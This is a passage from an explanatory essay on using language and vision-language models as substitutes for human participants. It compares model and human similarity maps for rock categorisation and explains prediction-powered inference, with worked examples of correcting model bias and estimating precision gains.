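| Human map, direct, model map | The GCM works and the model's ratings don't suit it. Neither use helps a researcher who has human ratings. |

Sanders and colleagues have run two of the three tests. With the core GCM, GPT-4o's map predicted the learners' answers better than the human map did, so only the three orders that rank the model map above the human map remain possible. For Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, the human map predicted better. They did not run the third test, which would ask the VLMs to predict the learners' answers directly. A less noisy human map could also change the result for GPT-4o.

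Two older studies come close to the missing comparison. *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2023) found that LLaMA's own predictions of people's choices were close to chance on a large set of gambles and on the horizon task. But a simple statistical layer, trained on human choices to read LLaMA's internal representations, predicted those choices better than specialised theories did. A model can evidently contain useful representations even if it is a poor simulated participant. However, the statistical layer was not a theory of choice, and it may have learned from the human data much of what a theory would need to explain.

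*Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions* (2024) compared language models with a theory that people decide by recalling similar past experiences. A small Mistral model was better at predicting people's strategies, but the theory was better at predicting how people explore when they have seen few examples. A single overall score would not have shown this difference, so the rock comparison should report early and late learning separately.

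Even if the VLM's direct predictions were the most accurate, it could still be predicting people's answers through a process nothing like a learner's. To test this, the researcher could have the VLM sort the rocks itself, then fit the GCM to those answers using the VLM's own map. The case for a shared process would be much stronger if the GCM described the VLM's answers as well as it describes people's, with similar settings, and still did so when the training examples changed.

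### Correcting a model with a small human sample

Most researchers who want to use a model's answers can't wait for these tests, but they don't have to assume the model is faithful. Hullman and colleagues explain that a model's answers can replace people's outright only if the training data doesn't include the kind of material under study and the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing.

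The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a model overestimates donations by one party's supporters by $2 and underestimates donations by the other party's supporters by $2. Its average error is zero, but its estimate of the difference between the parties is off by $4. Something similar happened in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, where the effect of credibility labels varied with political affiliation. This dependence on affiliation accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in people's ratings and 0.8% of the variation in Gemma 2's. High accuracy doesn't prevent such errors. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate produced estimates about 30% off, with 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

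One remedy is to measure the error and remove it:

corrected mean = model's mean for a large group + average of (person's answer − model's prediction for that person)

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose a model predicts the answers of 10,000 people from their backgrounds, and the predictions average 5.2. A researcher also questions 100 people, whose answers average 4.4. The model's predictions for those same 100 people average 5.0, which is 0.6 too high, so the corrected mean is 5.2 − 0.6 = 4.6.

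The corrected estimate differs from the 100 people's average answer of 4.4 because the model predicted lower answers for them (5.0) than for the large group (5.2). The sample seems to include, by chance, too many people who tend to give low answers, and the correction adjusts for that.

The gain in precision depends on how much the differences between people and predictions vary. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2.0 and the differences have one of 1.5, the standard errors are:

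people alone: 2.0 ÷ √100 = 0.20

corrected: 1.5 ÷ √100 = 0.15

To reach 0.15 without a model, the researcher would need (2.0 ÷ 0.15)² ≈ 178 people. This ignores the uncertainty in the model's mean, which is tiny with 10,000 predictions.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, show that the corrected mean estimates the right value even if the model is badly biased, but the method has its own assumptions. The 100 people and the 10,000 profiles must represent the same population, if necessary after weighting, so asking about one invented profile 10,000 times would not work. The same model and prompt must produce both sets of predictions, and the model must not have learned from the 100 people's answers, or its errors will look too small. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that the usual formulas become unreliable with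 fewer than 20 people. The correction applies only to the question those people answered, and in an experiment the researcher needs answers from people in every condition whose average she wants to correct.

Even then, as Hullman and colleagues stress, the method is right on average over many samples, and any single estimate can still be wrong.

### Why not just ask people?

A model can still help a researcher who has to recruit people anyway. In the example, it saves her 78 participants, but the example assumes a good model. To shrink the standard deviation from 2.0 to 1.5, well-calibrated predictions have to account for 44% of the variation in people's answers, a correlation of about 0.66. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built reached about 0.2. At that level, 100 people plus the model's predictions give only as much precision as 104 people alone.

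A poor model can even make matters worse. If its predictions vary as much as people's answers and correlate with them at 0.2, the corrected estimate from 100 people is only as precise as an ordinary one from about 63. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving the model an adjustable weight:

corrected mean = people's mean + weight × (model's mean for the large group − model's mean for the sample)

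A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 leaves the model out. With enough data to choose the weight well, the researcher's estimate should be no worse than one based on people alone.

Gains in practice have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions. Wei and Zhu tested 83 questions from two large American surveys, using census data for the large group. When estimating averages, conventional statistical predictors added the equivalent of 7% to 12% more respondents, and language models added less. So for now, the objection is often right. At $50 an interview, 1,275 extra respondents would be worth over $60,000, but in a laboratory study that pays 100 students $5 each, a similar gain would save about $65, which probably isn't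 worth the effort.

The model is more useful when a researcher has many questions and can't afford enough people for all of them. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses past comparisons of people and models to predict which new questions a model will answer badly, so that the researcher can collect more human answers to those questions. Suppose the differences between people's answers and the model's predictions have a standard deviation of 1 on one question and 3 on another. With 400 human answers to collect and equal interest in both questions, the best split is 100 for the first and 300 for the second.

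Before using a model, a researcher can also ask how much human data it can replace. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines a model's equivalent sample size as the smallest amount of human data with which a conventional algorithm predicts people as well as the model does. If that size is 40 people, she could get equally good predictions by recruiting 40 people and using the algorithm on their data.

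Hullman and colleagues discuss using simulations before collecting human data, to choose which of many possible experiments to run on people. This works poorly if the researcher keeps every statistically significant simulated effect. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate effects are real. At roughly the rates Cui and colleagues found, the simulation would produce significant results for about 8 of the 10 real effects and about 68 of the 90 others. Only about one in ten of the effects kept would be real, the same proportion as before the simulation. Ranking candidates by the size of the simulated effect may work better, and laboratories could test this by publishing their simulated rankings alongside the human results.

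A model doesn't need to resemble people to check a procedure for mistakes. Twelve social scientists tried software that Liu and colleagues built to turn published studies into programs, and they reviewed 98 points it had flagged as missing, unclear or contradictory in the studies' descriptions.

The objection is weaker when the model is a proxy, because the psychologist still needs people's choices to test her theory, and the model replaces only the ratings. Lin describes work by Trott in which GPT-4's word ratings replaced those of small human samples in statistical analyses without changing the direction or size of the effects.

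Correcting the average rating would do little for a map like that of the rocks, though, because subtracting 0.6 from every similarity rating leaves their order, and so the map, unchanged. Errors do more harm when they differ between kinds of pairs. To look for such errors, the psychologist could have volunteers rate a few hundred randomly chosen pairs, half of them containing two rocks of the same type, and compare the model's errors in the two halves. If the model overrated the similarity of same-type pairs much more than that of mixed pairs, it would probably be recognising the rocks.
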